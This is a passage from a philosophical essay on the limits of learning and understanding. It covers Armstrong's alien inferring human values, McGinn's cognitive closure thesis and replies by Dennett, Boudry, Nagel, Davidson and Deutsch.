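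One commenter suggests finding facts that people have a motive to lie about, then checking whether their public or private statements are more accurate. Armstrong answers that psychologists who run such tests already start with a human understanding of minds. Still, the test would probably work for statements about the world, because the alien can check them herself. It works less well for statements about what people want, because she has no independent record of their wants.

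Another commenter would rather trade with aliens than question them, and would learn what they value from how they spend their energy. Armstrong replies that an alien who judged humans this way might conclude that they don't want to be rich, because they ignore many chances to profit that the alien can see. To avoid this mistake, the alien would have to tell whether humans hadn't noticed a chance, didn't care about it, or couldn't follow through on it.

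Armstrong separates two versions of his suggestion. In the strong version, even a perfectly rational observer with unlimited time couldn't learn an alien's mind. In the weak version, a clever observer with plenty of data couldn't do it in a reasonable time. He is unsure whether the problem is unsolvable, because an observer who starts with a few correct assumptions might be able to learn the rest from observation. His story shows how a wrong assumption can survive a great deal of evidence, but it doesn't show that this must happen. He also accepts that the alien in the story may predict human behaviour better than humans do. Her mistake would then show up mainly in how she treated people, for instance if she tried to give them what they shouted for.

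### What a mind can perceive and what it can conceive

Consciousness seems to be a better candidate for something observable but unlearnable, because people observe their own experience directly. McGinn (1989), in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?*, argues that humans will never understand how the brain produces consciousness. He calls a mind *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property or theory. He thinks humans may be closed to the explanation of consciousness, as monkeys are to electrons.

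He separates this from being unable to perceive something. Humans can't see ultraviolet light, but they have a concept of it and a good theory of it. By contrast, he imagines a mind that works as Hume thought human minds did, with every idea a copy of something it has perceived. Such a mind could notice that the pressure of a gas in a sealed container rises with its temperature, and wonder why. But it could never work out the explanation, because it can't perceive molecules and so couldn't think of them.

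McGinn's main argument has five steps:

1. Some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, explains how brain states produce experience.
2. Introspection shows people their experience but not how it depends on the brain, so it doesn't show them P.
3. The senses show only the brain's spatial properties, and no spatial property would make the connection intelligible.
4. Reasoning from what the senses show about the brain leads only to properties that help explain that physical evidence. Neither consciousness nor P is needed for this.
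5. Humans therefore have no way to form a concept of P.

McGinn doesn't think consciousness is supernatural or even very complicated. It appeared early in evolution, well before language, and the theory that explains it might be simpler than many that humans already understand. Greater intelligence wouldn't help our descendants explain consciousness if they still formed their concepts of the world from perception and introspection. A mind that thought about brains the way we think about numbers might find the problem easy.

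The second step is plausible, and so is the fourth if it applies only to evidence about the brain. The weakness is that researchers can combine introspection with the senses, by recording what happens in a person's brain and asking what the person is experiencing. Similarly, a person can work out how far away a storm is from the delay between lightning and thunder, but not from either alone. The connection between brain records and reports also needs explaining, and explaining it might require P.

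To rule this out, McGinn needs his further principle that people form theoretical concepts by extending what they observe, as when they imagine molecules as very small objects. But he also accepts that quantum theory refers to properties nobody could perceive, so the principle can't be very strict. The third step relies on his prediction that readers who try to imagine a perceptible property of the brain that would remove the mystery will fail. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, describes the whole thesis as an intuition based on naive empiricism. That is a little harsh, since McGinn does give an argument, but its decisive steps depend on what he finds conceivable.

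McGinn's second argument is about bats. A general theory of how brains produce experience would explain how a bat's brain produces the experience of echolocation, so anyone who understood the theory would know what that experience is like. McGinn thinks humans can't know this, because people can form concepts only of the kinds of experience they have. He concludes that humans can't understand the general theory either. The argument is valid, but its most disputed point, that humans can't conceive of a bat's experience, is a premise.

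Even if P is out of reach, people can learn to predict a good deal about consciousness. An anaesthetist, for example, can usually predict when a patient will lose it. Consciousness is therefore partly learnable, if learning means being able to predict, and McGinn's conclusion is about explaining consciousness. P would matter most for predictions that nobody can easily check, such as what echolocation is like for a bat.

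### The monkey is not puzzled

The philosopher Daniel Dennett finds McGinn's thesis embarrassing. In *The Brain and its Boundaries* (1991), a review of the book in which McGinn reprinted his argument, Dennett points out that a monkey can't understand questions about electrons any more than it can understand the answers, so it isn't "baffled, not even a little bit". But humans understand the questions about consciousness quite well. Dennett asks McGinn for an example of a creature that definitely understands a question but could never understand its answer.

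This is a good objection to the monkey example, but not to cognitive closure in general. McGinn had already written that a mind may recognise a problem but be unable even to formulate the solution, and his gas-watching mind is meant as an example. Dennett can fairly reply that this mind is imaginary. But he may need the principle that whoever understands a question can understand its answer, and his only argument for it is the lack of a convincing counterexample.

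The eavesdropper from the section on ciphers comes close to what Dennett asks for. She understands the question of whether the hidden number is odd, but she probably can't find the answer by any efficient method. Her case shows that understanding a question doesn't guarantee finding the answer, but she would understand the answer if someone told her. Dennett wants a case in which the creature couldn't understand the answer even after hearing it. That is much harder to produce, because describing it in detail seems to require the concepts the creature lacks. A simpler creature would avoid this difficulty, but simpler creatures tend not to ask questions.

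Dennett also argues from language against McGinn's allies Noam Chomsky and Jerry Fodor. They hold that humans can parse, and presumably understand, an unlimited number of sentences, so Dennett asks why humans couldn't understand the ones that best express the solution to the problem of consciousness. His argument assumes that a human language contains such sentences. Someone whose language had no words for anything smaller than a grain of sand could also form endlessly many sentences, but none of them would be about molecules.

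McGinn says that an explanation of experience would need a level of description that is neither the surface of experience nor the brain's physical hardware. Dennett's most constructive point is that cognitive science already has such a level, the one at which programmers describe software. He adds that McGinn hasn't looked at it closely. This weakens McGinn's claim that no such concepts are available, but it doesn't establish that software concepts explain experience, which is what the two disagree about. Dennett accepts that some things may be forever beyond human understanding, but he doesn't accept that McGinn has found one.

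### Minds with tools

Dennett observes that a brain probably couldn't manage long division, let alone calculus, without pencil and paper. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) develops this into a general reply to those who think some problems will always be beyond human understanding. *Human intelligence*, an article in The Conversation, makes a similar point about the senses. Nobody can feel a gravitational wave or see an X-ray, but people have built instruments that detect both.

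*The end of science?* argues that people can combine devices for extending the mind in endlessly many ways. Anyone who calls something a permanent mystery should therefore show that no possible combination would bring us closer to solving it.

The reply succeeds against arguments that start from the limits of an unaided brain. It doesn't show that people with tools can understand everything, because an endless supply of combinations may still leave something out. Programmers can combine programs without limit, but every combination is another program, so none of them solves the halting problem. McGinn did try to give a general reason why adding tools wouldn't help, which is that people using them would still form their concepts from perception and introspection. The reason is weak, as the storm example suggests, but it is the kind of argument that Boudry and colleagues ask for. A problem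 may also be closed to us even if nobody has shown that it is.

A related dispute concerns what counts as access to a theory. In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), Vlerick and Boudry distinguish being unable to represent the true theory from being unable to feel that one understands it. They argue that McGinn establishes at most the second. Physicists can write down and use quantum physics, for example, though Dennett recalls Richard Feynman saying that nobody understood it.

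*An Evaluation of McGinn's Thesis of Cognitive Closure*, a reply in Turkish, objects that representing a theory isn't enough and that access also requires an inner grasp of it. Vlerick and Boudry's standard is better for the learning claim, since someone who can use a theory to predict has learned what the claim requires. The objection has more force for McGinn's question of why brain activity produces experience at all, because a formula that people could apply but not understand might leave them as puzzled as before.

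### Nine-year-olds for life

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel defends the more general idea that reality may include things human beings could never conceive. Edward sets out the argument in *Has Nagel uncovered a form of idealism?* People who never developed beyond the mental age of nine would lack the concepts for some features of the world that we can conceive. There could also be beings as far above us as we are above these people, and they might conceive of things that we can't.

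This is hard to fault as an argument for a possibility. It would be strange if the limit of what exists coincided with the limit of what one species can think about. But the argument provides no example, and it doesn't show that we have noticed anything we can't conceive. The astronomer Martin Rees, quoted in Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite?*, suggests that physics may depend on concepts we aren't aware of, as a monkey is unaware of Darwinism. Something we don't notice at all is not a counterexample to the claim that whatever is observable is learnable.

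Edward adds a version that comes closer to the learning claim. The permanent nine-year-olds might be unable to conceive of some feature of their own minds. In the same way, our experiences might have features that we can't conceive of. We would then be observing those experiences without being able to describe them fully.

Nagel thinks that anyone who rejects his conclusion, including Donald Davidson, is an idealist, someone who makes the world depend on minds. Edward disputes the label because one can hold that everything is of a kind we could conceive and still believe that mountains would exist if everyone died. This answers the charge of idealism against Davidson, but not Nagel's argument about the nine-year-olds.

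### Languages nobody could translate

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) criticises the idea of a conceptual scheme, a system of concepts through which people organise their experience. He treats two groups as having different schemes only if neither can translate the other's language. His first, very short argument is that any evidence that we couldn't interpret some activity in our language would equally be evidence that the activity wasn't speech.

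People often attribute this argument to him, but he calls it unsatisfactory as it stands, because it makes translatability part of the definition of a language. Humpback whales are a useful test because, as a commenter on Armstrong's post notes, scientists have studied their long songs for decades without really understanding them. It would be rash to conclude either that the whales are saying something or that they aren't.

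In his longer argument, Davidson asks what would make an untranslatable activity a language. One answer is that it organises the world. Organising a cupboard means arranging the things in it, so a language that organises the world must pick out things in the world, and Davidson thinks we could recognise this only if it picked out much the same things as ours. Another answer is that the language fits all possible evidence, which for Davidson means no more than that its sentences are true. An alien scheme would then be largely true but untranslatable.

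He rejects this too, because he thinks we have no grasp of truth in a language apart from translation. He relies on a test that the logician Alfred Tarski proposed for theories of truth. A theory of truth for French, for example, should yield results such as "'La neige est blanche' is true if and only if snow is white". The words "snow is white" translate the French sentence, so we couldn't state this result without a translation.

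Translation in turn requires assumptions about what the speaker believes. If a friend points at a ketch and calls it a yawl (both are two-masted sailing boats), he may have misjudged the position of a mast, or he may use "yawl" differently. His remark depends on both what he believes and what he means by his words, much as the woman's purchase depends on both her goal and her rule for choosing. Davidson's solution is *charity*, the policy of interpreting people so that we count most of their beliefs as true. He thinks we must do this to understand anyone.

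The principle of charity explains well how interpretation starts, and it resembles the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, but it doesn't guarantee the right answer. Armstrong's alien also tries to make the best sense of people, and she ends up with a coherent theory that takes the wrong statements seriously.

The argument supports the conclusion that we could never be in a position to judge that someone had concepts radically different from ours. It supports the further conclusion that no such concepts are possible only if we assume that whatever is true can be put into our language. Nagel's nine-year-olds could reason the same way. They would find that they had no grasp of truth apart from translation into their own language, and might wrongly conclude that nothing was true beyond what that language could express.

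### An inexplicable region next door

The physicist David Deutsch gives a different argument against permanent mysteries in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). Suppose that science can explain our region of reality, but that an inexplicable region beyond it can affect ours. Our explanations then depend on something inexplicable, and they seem to work only as long as we avoid asking certain questions. Our region would therefore be inexplicable too.

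This is a strong argument against an unexplained region that could interfere with anything at any time. If a spirit might move any planet whenever it liked, an astronomer who predicted an orbit correctly would just be lucky. But an unexplained influence can be limited. In the stream where every second bit copies the one before, the free bits may come from a source no one can predict or explain, and a learner can still rely on the copying rule.

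Deutsch could reply that this is prediction, not explanation, and that nobody has explained the stream until they can say why the free bits never break the rule. That may be right about the stream as a whole, but it requires explanations to be complete, and anyone who accepts that requirement has already ruled out a world that is only partly explicable. Chemists can explain why hydrogen burns although nobody has yet explained why electrons have the mass they do, and the chemists' explanation would still be good if nobody ever found out.
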